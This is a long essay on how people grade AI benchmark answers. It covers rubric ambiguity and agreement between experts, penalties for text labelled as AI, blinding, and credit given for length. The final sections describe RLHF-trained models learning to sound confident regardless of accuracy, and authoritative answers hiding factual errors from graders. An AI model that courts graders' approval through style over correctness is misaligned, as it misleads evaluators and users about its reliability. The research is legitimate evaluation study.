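Even with a detailed rubric, experts often disagree about whether an answer contains what the rubric requires. On HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, two physicians who judge the same answer by the same yes/no criterion reach opposite verdicts about 22% of the time. A detailed rubric should still prevent the disagreement that can arise when specialists rate a whole consultation and each cares about different things, because it gives every grader the same list of points to check.

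### From one score to a checklist

In holistic scoring, a grader reads the whole answer and gives it one score, as bar graders do on their six-point scale. Graders can also score one attribute at a time. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) includes instructions for scoring a single attribute of a school essay from 1 to 6. The instructions describe anchor papers, real student essays that a committee picked to illustrate the score points.

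Point-by-point scoring gives credit for particular content. *MoveBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI fitness coaching, scores an exercise plan out of seven, with one point each for requirements such as stating its difficulty level, keeping to the right duration and warning about risks.

Many recent AI benchmarks use yes/no criteria instead. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had lawyers and finance professionals write 10 to 30 criteria for each of 1,100 questions, with weights from −10 to 10. Each criterion had to test only one thing, contain everything needed to check it, and be objective enough that most readers would reach the same verdict.

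Experts found it easier to agree on what an answer should do, such as explain a tax risk, than on whether it had done so. They agreed 93.9% of the time on whether the criteria were valid, but when two experts used the criteria to grade answers to 101 of the tasks, their kappa was only 0.589.

### Where ambiguity gets in

"The answer is factually accurate" looks like a clear criterion. But suppose an answer about ibuprofen for back pain gives the correct dose and doesn't mention kidney disease. One grader passes it because every statement is true, while another fails it because the omission could hurt someone. *Autorubric* (2026) reports this kind of split in a check of its own labels, where disagreements about factual accuracy typically came down to whether an omission counted as an error. Two narrower criteria would settle the matter:

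- Every statement about how much ibuprofen to take is correct. Ignore anything the answer leaves out.
- The answer tells people with kidney disease to ask a doctor before taking ibuprofen. A general warning about "health problems" is not enough.

Two graders would now probably give the same verdicts. But the rubric's author had to decide that kidney disease deserves its own criterion and that, say, stomach ulcers don't.

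Rubrics are often ambiguous because they use vague adjectives. In the *Autorubric* check, agreement was lowest, at a kappa of 0.51, on the length of a reply, where graders must choose between "just right" and "too brief". Numbers can be vague too. One MoveBench criterion requires a heart rate near 100 beats per minute, with an allowed variation of "10–15". A plan that reaches 113 passes if the grader allows 15 but fails if the grader allows 10.

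Partial credit requires graders to judge how much of a criterion an answer has met. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a three-level scale ("fully met", "partly met" or "not met") with a plain yes or no. Agreement between people and model graders was about 20 percentage points higher with yes or no. Some of that gain is automatic, because two graders who chose "fully met" and "partly met" may give the same verdict once the middle option is gone.

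Yes/no scoring doesn't help graders agree much if one criterion contains several demands. MoveBench, for example, has a single yes/no criterion for whether an exercise plan suits the user's sex, weight, joint pain, and available space and time. Under the written rule, a plan that ignores any one of these gets zero, but a grader who finds that too harsh may pass a plan that gets four of the five right.

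Rubric writers also can't foresee every good answer. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) built rubrics from instructors' solutions to business school cases. One question asks whether a hospital should promote an excellent doctor whose conduct clashes with its collaborative culture. Suppose the instructor's solution recommends against promotion, and a model makes a good case for promoting the doctor on a trial basis. A strict grader would give the model's answer little credit, while another might give it full credit for the quality of its reasoning.

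Negative criteria cause a different kind of confusion. A PRBench rubric might include "The response discusses IRC Section 355", a part of the US tax code, because that section is irrelevant to the question. The model then loses points if the grader answers "yes". Such criteria are common. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's AI summaries, counted 41,180 criteria for 3,474 conversations, and about 30% of the criteria described content to avoid.

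### What physicians disagreed about on HealthBench

According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, which cover 5,000 conversations. Physicians also checked the criteria, but a model grader, GPT-4.1, produces the published scores. To test GPT-4.1's grading, OpenAI collected physicians' verdicts on a large sample of answers.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, re-analysed those verdicts to find out why physicians disagree. The data contain 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one model answer with one criterion. Physicians gave a pass in 77.0% of judgments and split on 22.5% of cases. Since 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, a split usually means one vote each way. Pairs of physicians agreed about 78% of the time, which at a 77% pass rate gives a kappa of roughly 0.38.

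These verdicts cover only 34 "consensus" criteria, which apply to many conversations. In the sample from *Does the Citation Matter?*, shared criteria like these made up about 15% of all criteria, and physicians wrote each of the others for a single conversation. Physicians might agree more on the specific criteria, since there is less to interpret, but the re-analysis can't test this.

### How much of the variation is disagreement?

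Borgohain and Mariathas split the variation in verdicts into three parts. Differences in how easy the criteria were to pass accounted for 15.8%, and differences in how strictly physicians graded accounted for 2.4%. They interpret the residual 81.8% as disagreement specific to each case, plus physicians' inconsistency with themselves.

That interpretation overstates the disagreement. The statistical model has no term for the individual answer, so its residual includes differences between answers as well as disagreement between physicians. If one answer clearly meets a criterion and another clearly doesn't, that difference adds to the residual even when every physician agrees on both.

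The rate of disagreement makes it possible to separate the two. Score a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The squared difference between two physicians' verdicts is then 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree, so its average is simply the disagreement rate, about 0.22. The average squared difference between two independent draws is always twice their variance. The variance due to disagreement is therefore

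$$\frac{0.22}{2} = 0.11, \qquad \frac{0.11}{0.1807} \approx 61\%$$

where 0.1807 is the total variance. Disagreement thus accounts for about 61% of the variation, including the 2.4% from severity. The full breakdown is:

| Source of variation in verdicts | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some criteria are easier to pass | 0.029 | 16% |
| Some answers are better, and physicians agree on this | 0.042 | 23% |
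| Some physicians are more severe | 0.004 | 2% |
| Other disagreement between physicians | 0.106 | 59% |

More than a quarter of the 81.8% residual is therefore not disagreement at all.

This calculation assumes that the physicians who graded a case were effectively chosen at random from the panel, and that the disagreement rate and the total variance apply to the same mix of cases. The 0.22 comes from a model that allows for differences between criteria. Using the raw 22.5% instead would raise the share to 62%. The 23% also covers everything the physicians agreed on, so it could include mistakes or biases they share.

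Even the corrected figure leaves a lot of disagreement. But for a headline claim, the 2% for severity may matter more than the 59%, because severity doesn't average out over many verdicts. A variance of 0.0043 means physicians' pass rates differ with a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points. If three physicians share the grading equally, their severity will typically shift the model's pass rate by about four points. The other disagreements, if independent, would shift a pass rate based on 1,000 verdicts by only about one point.

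### Missing context and borderline answers

For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had separately labelled the kind of uncertainty involved. They called it reducible when the user had left out important context or phrased something ambiguously, and irreducible when medicine has no settled answer.

| Type of conversation | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
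| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed (odds ratio 2.55), while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Physicians can agree that the evidence on a treatment is unsettled and that a good answer should say so. But if a user doesn't mention their age or how long they have had a pain, physicians may assume different details and judge the same answer differently.

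The conversations in this comparison also differ in other ways, and the reported analysis doesn't hold the criterion constant. Physicians disagreed in 30.0% of cases when judging criteria about seeking context, a higher rate than for any other group of criteria. Part of the effect may therefore come from what physicians were judging rather than from the missing information.

Physicians also disagreed most about borderline answers, as examiners do about mid-range essays. Much of this pattern is automatic, because an answer is borderline only if some physicians pass it and others fail it. But a weaker pattern remained when Borgohain and Mariathas left out the case in question and estimated the answer's quality from other verdicts.

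Most of the other factors they tested explained little of the disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points. No medical specialty differed significantly from any other once they corrected for the number of comparisons. Criteria with more evaluative language produced more splits, but the effect was small.

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the choice of criterion explains very little of the variance in disagreement, between 3.6% and 6.9%. But percentages like these make real effects look small. Two graders either agree on a case or they don't, and even a good predictor of a yes-or-no outcome leaves most of the variance unexplained. Suppose physicians disagreed on 14% of cases for half of the criteria and on 30% for the other half. The choice of criterion would then more than double the rate of disagreement while explaining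 less than 4% of the variance. Missing context likewise explains only 3.4%.

Comparing the 34 criteria was also unlikely to show how much wording matters, because they had all been through a consensus process and there were no badly drafted ones to compare them with. To measure the effect of wording, researchers would have to give physicians two versions of the same criterion.

### Military planners and fitness coaches

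One way to make a criterion clearer is to spell out what counts as a pass or a fail. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) does this for military planning. Models read a packet of documents about an invented crisis and write a brief that defines the problem for a commander. Experts used the documents and US military doctrine to write 1,257 yes/no items for grading these briefs.

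Four qualified planners each graded the same 190 MA-Bench items across ten briefs. They split two against two on 26 items (14%), and their kappa was 0.42. That is close to HealthBench's 0.38, although the MA-Bench items are much more specific. The two values aren't strictly comparable, because kappa depends on how many answers pass, and ten briefs is a small sample. Still, written pass and fail conditions clearly didn't produce near-perfect agreement.

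It is hard to write a rubric item that covers every possible answer. For one published item, graders check whether a brief reports that the president declared a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast and warned that further killings would be met with force. A brief passes if it states both, and fails if it omits the no-fly zone or describes it as only proposed. Neither condition covers a brief that reports the no-fly zone but omits the warning. Under a general instruction, graders should fail any brief that doesn't fully meet the pass condition, but they have to remember to apply it.

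The planners had particular trouble with negative items. For one of these, they had to judge whether the brief treats an uncertain intelligence assessment as confirmed fact. If it doesn't, the grader must record a fail, which counts in the model's favour. A planner who thinks the brief got it right can easily record a pass instead, which penalises the model for a mistake it didn't make. The graders' notes suggested this confusion, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues later corrected 13 negative items that were worded the wrong way round. The planners had already finished grading by then, so their results don't show how well the corrected items work.

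A single slip of this kind can lower a score substantially. In MA-Bench, critically important items earn nine points, important ones five and slightly important ones two, while the worst mistakes lose nine. The score is the points earned minus the penalties, divided by the total available from positive items. If a brief is graded on one item of each kind, meets all three positive items and avoids the mistake, it should score 16/16, or 100%. If the grader wrongly records the mistake as present, the score falls to 7/16, or 44%. Real rubrics have 74 to 170 items, so one slip matters much less there, but a misunderstanding that affects every negative item would not average out.

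MoveBench's agreement figures look better. Three experts scored 300 criteria across 30 questions, and a senior expert reviewed their disagreements to produce a reference score for each criterion. Individual experts came within 0.2 points of the reference on 81% to 86% of criteria. But the senior expert built the reference partly from their scores, so Li, Bian and colleagues caution that these figures don't measure independent agreement between experts. For yes/no verdicts, two experts who matched the reference 86% and 81% of the time could agree with each other on 67% to 95% of criteria, depending on how many mistakes they shared.

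| Benchmark | Who graded | Amount graded | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 186 physicians, usually two per case | 29,511 cases | 78% of pairs, kappa about 0.38 |
| PRBench | Two legal or finance experts per task | 101 tasks | Kappa 0.589 |
| MA-Bench | Four military planners | 190 items | Kappa 0.42 |
| MoveBench | Three fitness experts | 300 criteria | 81% to 86% match with a reference based partly on their own scores |

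Total scores are usually more dependable than scores on single criteria, because many of the disagreements about single criteria cancel out. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people graded students' answers to economics tasks. Their agreement on individual criteria was often below 0.5 (Krippendorff's alpha), but their total scores were more stable.

Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, found the same pattern when three students of Korean graded 30 essays on 16 criteria. The intraclass correlation for a single reader was 0.605 for the total score, but only 0.09 to 0.19 for creativity and natural phrasing. A stable total can therefore hide how little graders agree on some of the criteria it includes.

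### The choices that move to the author

A shared rubric stops graders from choosing what to reward. In Patel and colleagues' study, three trained graders each wrote their own rubric for the same question, using the same case and the same instructor's solution, before grading the same model answer. Their rubrics differed in length by 3.6 criteria on average. Across ten such answers, only 46.7% of the pairs of scores fell within ten percentage points of each other, and one answer received scores ranging from 0% to 100%. Each grader applied their own rubric, so some of this spread may reflect how they read the answers. But a single official rubric would have hidden the differences between rubric writers, because only one writer's choices would have counted.

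The rubric writer's skill also matters, because careful graders can't make up for a rubric that lists the wrong things. In *RubricBench* (2026), people choosing the better of two answers were right 92.0% of the time with rubrics written by people, but only 61.0% of the time with rubrics written by a model, when guessing would get about 50%.

The weights in a rubric can change a result even if every grader's verdicts stay the same. In Park and Han's study, essays by language models scored 18 points higher out of 100 than essays by students. Spelling and suitable formality accounted for 45% of that lead, and the students did better on creative content. The rubric gave half its points to expression, compared with less than a quarter in the national framework it drew on. The models stayed ahead under the other weightings Park and Han tried, but the size of the lead depended partly on what the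 rubric's authors valued.

The rule for combining criteria into a score can matter even more. On Patel and colleagues' business cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% when it earned credit for each criterion separately, but 49.6% when an answer had to meet every criterion to count. Both figures come from the same verdicts on the same answers, and a developer could use either in a headline claim.

*GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival medical benchmark, criticises HealthBench because physicians wrote and weighted its criteria without explaining why some mattered more than others. GAPS generates its rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines, which makes the reasons easier to trace, but someone still has to choose the guidelines and decide how to turn them into points.

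Agreement statistics can't detect these choices, because everyone who uses the rubric applies the same ones. An author who demands too much lowers every grader's scores, just as a uniformly harsh panel would. Measuring the effect of these choices would require several experts to write rubrics for the same questions independently, and graders to apply each rubric to the same answers.

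## Do graders score differently when they think a machine wrote the answer?

Believing that a machine wrote a text tends to make readers score it slightly lower. Adding graders doesn't remove this expectation effect if everyone on the panel knows that the answers came from a model, because they all share the belief.

### What graders know about a student

Graders' expectations about students affected scores long before AI. In a typical experiment, graders score the same piece of work but are told different things about the student. Malouff and Thorsteinsson (2016), in *Bias in grading*, combined 23 analyses from 20 experiments, with 1,935 graders in total. The information concerned things like the student's ethnic background, looks or earlier results. On average, graders gave scores 0.36 standard deviations lower when they were told something that researchers expected to count against the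 student.

When everyone grades the same work, the standard deviation measures how much graders differ from one another. Among Starch and Elliott's teachers, it was about 7 to 9 points out of 100, so a bias of 0.36 standard deviations would be about 3 points. If bar exam graders are typically off by three-quarters of a point on their six-point scale, the same bias would be about a quarter of a point. As the bar exam case showed, an error that small can noticeably change a model's percentile.

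Malouff and Thorsteinsson found no significant difference between primary school and university work, or between kinds of information. With only 23 analyses, they could have missed any difference that wasn't large.

### Identical texts with different labels

Researchers can isolate the effect of believing that a machine wrote an answer by putting different labels on the same text. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis and colleagues (2024) had 1,050 people rate medical advice credited to a human, an AI or both. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathic when the label mentioned AI, even alongside a human, but just as easy to understand. A second study found the same pattern. The label may not have affected ratings of clarity because readers can judge that for themselves, whereas few can check whether advice is medically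 sound.

Raj, Berg and Seamans ran the largest set of experiments, in which about 27,000 people rated creative writing by ChatGPT. Ratings fell by 6.2% on average when readers learned that AI was involved, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced the penalty, including making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration.

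Some newer studies have found no significant penalty. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 American readers a very short story by Anthropic's Claude. The story averaged 4.72 out of 7 with a human name on it and 4.52 with Claude's. Readers clearly noticed the label, because they guessed that the human had spent 148 minutes on the story and Claude only 6. But the study was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the penalty runs from about −0.2 to 0.6 points, which includes both zero and the 0.3 points that a 6.2% drop would mean.

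*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) had 641 people each rate five pieces of relationship advice, drawn from 50 written by people and 50 by GPT-4. Quality ratings were lower when the label said "AI", by 0.12 points out of 5 for the human advice and 0.22 for GPT-4's. The p-value for this difference was 0.038, which missed the researchers' threshold of 0.01 but would pass the usual 0.05. The text itself made a larger difference, with GPT-4's advice scoring 0.44 points higher than the human advice across all labels.

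Labels can also change which of two texts people prefer. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), readers compared AI and human attempts at a literary style. They chose the AI's text 47.8% of the time with correct labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped. If correct and swapped labels had equal and opposite effects, correct labels would lower a model's win rate by about seven points compared with blind grading. Labels also affected model graders, which chose the AI's text only 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct.

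The penalty was unusually large in *Human or machine?* (2026), where people scored translations under both labels, which may have made the purpose of the experiment obvious. Researchers who study racial bias try to avoid this problem. Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* describes an experiment with 1,549 teachers that signalled the author's race only indirectly, because stating it overtly could have made the teachers suspicious. AI labels, by contrast, are nearly always overt. In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* (August 2026), students rated exam questions only slightly lower when the label credited ChatGPT.

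| Study | Participants | Text | Effect of an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reis and colleagues | 1,050 | Medical advice | 0.28 standard deviations less reliable, 0.27 less empathic |
| Raj, Berg and Seamans, as reported by Michigan Ross | About 27,000 | Creative writing | 6.2% lower |
| Todasco and Cesare | 254 | Very short stories | 0.20 points lower out of 7, not significant |
| Festor and colleagues | 641 | Relationship advice | 0.12 to 0.22 points lower out of 5, not significant at 0.01 |
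| *Human or machine?* | About 98, judging by its statistics | Translations | 1.3 points lower out of 15 |
| *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* | Students | Exam questions | Less than 0.4 points lower out of 7 |

The effect of a label may also depend on whether the text is true. Lin and Zhang showed science posts to 433 people and found that an AI label made true posts seem less credible and false ones more credible. If graders react the same way, they will underrate a model's correct answers and miss some of its mistakes. Adding a fixed number of points to every score wouldn't correct both errors.

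### Are experts less affected?

Most of these participants were ordinary readers, while the graders behind headline claims are usually experts. In *Do as AI say* (2021), physicians rated X-ray advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human. Radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points lower with the AI label. Physicians in internal and emergency medicine rated it 0.22 points lower, which wasn't statistically significant. The difference between the two groups could be chance, so it isn't good evidence that expertise makes the penalty worse.

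A follow-up with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), found only a marginal effect of the label. Its participants saw only correct advice, while the earlier participants had also seen incorrect advice. The researchers suggest this may be one reason for the difference, because people forgive an AI's errors less readily than a human's.

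Other studies gave experts text with no label. Licensed clinicians in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025) did no better than chance at guessing who had written psychological advice, but they gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* (2025), medical experts rated students' essays higher when they correctly guessed that a student had written them. Neither result shows that belief changed the score. A clinician may first judge advice to be poor and then conclude that a machine wrote it.

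In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tried to separate the effect of suspecting AI from the effect of AI use itself. Five admissions officers at an American master's program each read up to 100 essays. They used six-point scales to rate each essay's quality and how likely it was that AI had written it. The analysis adjusted for a language model's assessment of the essay's quality, whether detection software classed it as AI-written, and facts about the applicant. Each step towards "very likely AI" still went with a quality rating about 0.11 points lower, or about half a point from one end of the scale to the other. Once the analysis accounted for the officers' suspicions, the software's classification made no detectable difference to the rating.

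The admissions result is suggestive, but the language model's assessments correlated with the officers' ratings at only 0.70. The officers may have noticed real weaknesses that the model's assessments missed, and become suspicious because of them. The program had also banned AI, so some officers may have been punishing rule-breaking. Graders scoring a model for a benchmark don't have that reason to mark it down.

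It isn't clear that the penalty is shrinking as more people use AI. Raj, Berg and Seamans collected their data between March 2023 and June 2024, and leave open whether the penalty will last. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, published in June 2026, people still found advice more credible when it came from a nurse. Those with more experience of AI rated every source higher, not just AI. Attitudes may matter more than experience. Todasco and Cesare found that people who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story when it had Claude's name on it, while people who liked AI were about equally willing to recommend either version. Researchers would need to repeat the same experiment with the same texts over several years to show a decline.

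### Graders with a stake in the result

A grader's own interests could push a model's score up instead. In the bar exam study, two authors graded GPT-4's essays themselves, and AI companies pay outside experts to grade their models' work. An author may want a striking result, and a paid expert may want to be hired again. Even an honest grader who can't decide between a 4 and a 5 may give the model the 5 every time.

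To show that having a stake in the result changes how graders score, researchers would need graders with and without a stake to score the same answers, ideally with the stakes assigned at random. Without this comparison, a conflict of interest is a good reason to be suspicious of the scores, but researchers can't tell how much it changed them or in which direction.

In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three physicians compared ChatGPT 3.5's answers to 70 real medication questions with hospital physicians' answers, and preferred the physicians' answers 97% to 100% of the time. All three graders had co-written the paper, and physicians might be expected to side with their colleagues. But ChatGPT made serious mistakes, such as describing an insulin as a painkiller, so it may have deserved its low scores.

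Krichevsky and colleagues describe a Danish study of similar questions with nearly the opposite result. Its graders, who were neither independent nor blinded, rated ChatGPT 3.5's answers at least as good as the physicians' in 39 of 49 cases, and ChatGPT 4.0's in 48 of 49. Both studies tested version 3.5, but they used different questions, physicians and graders, so we can't tell from their scores how much of the gap, if any, came from the graders' interests.

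The peer check in the bar exam study can't settle the question either, because the authors didn't publish the peers' scores. We also can't assume that a grader's stake in a good result cancels out the penalty for a machine author, since the two effects could be very different in size.

### Secret exam entries at Reading

Graders can't react to a machine author if they don't know there is one. In summer 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues secretly submitted GPT-4's answers to real exams at the University of Reading in England (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). They set up accounts for 33 fake students and entered take-home exams in five undergraduate psychology modules. Some exams asked for short answers and others for a 1,500-word essay. The researchers removed reference lists and added basic formatting but otherwise left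 GPT-4's text unchanged.

The AI's work made up about 5% of the submissions in each module. Graders scored it anonymously alongside students' work under the university's normal procedures, which included calibration for modules with several graders. None of them knew about the study. In the Minnesota law school experiment, by contrast, the graders knew that one of the exams was ChatGPT's.

Graders flagged four of the 63 AI submissions (6%) for suspected misconduct of any kind, and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. Yet Scarfe and colleagues report that nearly all the graders knew students might cheat with AI, and that some had put exam questions into ChatGPT to compare its answers with suspicious ones.

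The AI submissions scored about five points out of 100 higher than the students' on average, or just over half a grade boundary. 16% of student submissions scored higher than the median AI submission.

The five-point lead is less certain than the detection rate. Some students in the comparison group had probably used AI too. The AI did worse than the students in the one final-year module, but that module had only three AI submissions, so the difference could easily be chance. Scarfe and colleagues left the four flagged submissions out of the grade comparison. The results come from one department and a model that is now more than three years old.

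An AI company would find this design hard to copy. Researchers at the University of Reading could hide the AI's answers among student work that was already coming in, and the university let them run the study without the graders' consent. Experts who sign up to evaluate AI know they will probably see answers written by a machine.

### Can graders still be blinded?

Removing the author's name is enough only if graders can't tell from the writing whether a person or a machine wrote the answer. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested whether nine freelancers could identify AI-written text among news and magazine articles, half of which were by AI. The four who rarely or never wrote with AI did little better than chance. The five who often wrote with it were very accurate, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles.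 They noticed words that AI uses often, such as "crucial", as well as formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings.

Individual readers were less reliable than the group. One of the five caught only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none when the researchers had told the model to write more like a human. The group was also small, and it was not typical of frequent users because Russell and colleagues had looked for people similar to their best performer.

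Other readers do much worse. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts, some by models from six families, and found that participants couldn't tell machine from human writing. The admissions officers were in between, and would find an AI essay more suspicious than a human one about 70% of the time.

The three graders in Krichevsky and colleagues' study were supposedly blinded, but they identified ChatGPT's answers 98.6% to 100% of the time. Telling the answers apart was unusually easy because the graders saw the two side by side and ChatGPT's were typically more than twice as long.

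A rough calculation shows how much of the AI penalty could survive blinding. Suppose graders suspect a share $h$ of the AI's answers and a share $f$ of the human ones, and give a penalty $d$ to any answer they suspect. The model's disadvantage compared with the humans is then

$$(h - f) \times d$$

If graders suspect human and machine answers equally often of being machine-written, the penalty cancels out. The table uses a penalty of 0.28 standard deviations, the drop in perceived reliability that Reis and colleagues found.

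| Graders | AI texts suspected | Human texts suspected | Remaining disadvantage (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues: people who rarely or never write with AI | 57% | 52% | 0.01 |
| Isley and colleagues: admissions officers | About 72% | About 34% | 0.11 |
| Russell and colleagues: people who often write with AI | 93% | 4% | 0.25 |

(The admissions officers' rates are estimates that assume half of the essays were by AI.)

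Blinding removes nearly all of the penalty with inexperienced readers, but only about a tenth of it with experienced ones. The calculation assumes that suspicion lowers scores as much as an explicit label does, which may be too pessimistic. People who write with AI every day may also think better of it, and so penalise it less. Still, many professionals now use AI at work, so expert panels probably include more people who can recognise its style than they did in 2023. OpenAI acknowledges that graders in GDPval may have been able to identify some of the models' work.

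Disguising AI text doesn't reliably hide that a machine wrote it. When Russell and colleagues had AI articles paraphrased, the majority vote of five experienced readers still identified every one as AI-written. Adding spelling mistakes, as the Maryland law professors planned to do, removes only one clue and could lower the model's score.

Researchers can check whether blinding worked by asking graders to guess the author of each answer after scoring. If the guesses are no better than chance, knowledge of the true author can't explain much of the difference in scores. If they are very accurate, the grading wasn't blind in practice, but not necessarily biased. Krichevsky and colleagues' graders may have recognised ChatGPT partly by its mistakes, for which they would have been right to deduct marks.

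## Do long and confident answers get too much credit?

Blinding hides an author's name, but graders can still see that an answer is long, well organised and confidently worded. They notice these features at once, while checking whether the answer is true takes time and sometimes knowledge they don't have. A grader in a hurry is therefore tempted to judge by these features, which often works because good answers tend to have them.

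Language models are very good at writing answers that look good, partly because companies train them on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The company then trains the language model to get higher predicted scores. If people overrate confident answers, the reward model will too, and the language model will learn to sound confident whether or not it becomes more accurate.

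The resulting error favours the machine even when graders can't tell which answers it wrote. If graders give an undeserved 0.1 points for every 50 extra words, a model that writes 150 more words than the people it is compared with gains 0.3 points. Adding graders with the same habit doesn't remove the error, and neither does comparing answers side by side.

### Length in student essays

Longer essays usually get higher scores. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) cites a review in which most studies found correlations of 0.50 to 0.70 between length and score. On the essay in the SAT, a US college admissions test, word count explained 39% of the variation in scores.

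Better writers may write more, so Fleckenstein and colleagues accounted for students' proficiency when they analysed 2,389 timed English essays by school students in Germany and Switzerland, which trained graders had scored from 0 to 5. The students' English proficiency and background explained 38% of the variation in scores, and adding length raised this to 62%. Among equally proficient students, an essay with 82 more words (one standard deviation) scored about 0.3 points higher. Some of that difference may be deserved, since the proficiency measures were incomplete and a good argument needs some space.

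In a second study, 84 trainee teachers scored short, medium and long essays that professional graders had rated equally good. The trainees gave the short essays 3.11 on average and the long ones 2.70. The trainees may have undervalued length, or the professionals may have overvalued it. If the professionals overvalued it, a long essay they scored 3 would be worse than a short essay they scored 3, and the trainees would have been right to mark it down. Experience doesn't seem to stop graders from overvaluing length, because two earlier studies found that length was slightly more closely related to experienced graders' scores than to novices'.

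A student needs some skill to write a long essay in a foreign language in 30 minutes. A language model can write 600 words as easily as 200, so length is much weaker evidence of its ability.

### ChatGPT and the doctors on Reddit

Length was a major issue in one of the most widely reported medical comparisons. For *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) randomly chose 195 questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors volunteer answers, and put them to ChatGPT in December 2022. Three members of a team of health professionals judged each pair of replies, which were unlabelled and in random order.

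The graders preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of the 585 judgements. On a five-point scale, they gave its replies an average of 4.13 for quality and 3.65 for empathy, compared with 3.26 and 2.15 for the doctors'. But ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the doctors' only 52. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at the longer replies from doctors, ChatGPT's lead shrank:

| Doctors' replies included | ChatGPT preferred |
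|---|---|
| All | 78.6% |
| Longer than the median | 71.4% |
| Longest quarter | 62.0% |

A bias towards length would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if longer replies contained more useful advice. Even the last row doesn't compare replies of equal length. Three-quarters of the doctors' replies had 62 words or fewer, and the published averages and quartiles imply that the longest quarter averaged at most about 175 words.

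Mirella Lapata, a professor of natural language processing, made the same objection in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*. She said that without controlling for length, we can't know whether the graders were judging style or content. James Davenport, a professor of information technology, thought length and style had surely made it obvious who wrote each answer. He pointed to a question about a swallowed toothpick. The doctor wrote that the toothpick had probably passed into the intestines, while ChatGPT wrote that without symptoms it was "safe to assume" the toothpick had passed through the digestive system. Davenport considered the doctor's answer more accurate, but all three graders preferred ChatGPT's.

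Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that the graders were coauthors and didn't assess accuracy separately. The doctors were unpaid volunteers posting in public, which may have kept their answers short. *Machine-Made Empathy?*, a letter responding to the study, suggests the setting may also have affected how much empathy they expressed.

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* reports the same preference in a large sample of online participants. ChatGPT's replies contained more medical information as well as more reassurance and structure, so at least some of the extra length was useful. In October 2026, *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* reported that graders rated GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro well above doctors on most criteria. The doctors' answers again came from Reddit.

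Graders don't always prefer longer answers, though. In the study by Krichevsky and colleagues, they almost always preferred the physicians' answers, which had a median of 77 words, to ChatGPT's, which had a median of 186.

### How confidence hides mistakes

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether confident wording makes errors harder to notice. The researchers told several models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, or gave them no instruction about tone. Crowdworkers who couldn't see these instructions checked the answers for mistakes. The researchers checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates.

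| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% of answers |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained the most factual errors, but crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. The cautious answers were probably more accurate because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

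The researchers' figures are imprecise because their percentages imply that they checked only about 50 to 60 answers of each kind, so 24.6% is 14 answers and 12.5% is six. They also knew what they were testing, which could have biased their judgments. Still, the gap between their figures and the crowdworkers' is too wide for chance to explain easily.

The crowdworkers probably worked fast. They earned £0.60 for checking two answers and typically made over £13 an hour, or less than three minutes per pair. They were told to look facts up, but at that pace they had little time to do it.

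A separate group scored the answers for overall quality, and these scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. Hosking and colleagues caution that assertiveness may raise the scores, or good answers may seem more assertive. In an earlier part of the study, a factual error lowered the quality score much less than a refusal to answer did.

### Training a model to convince graders

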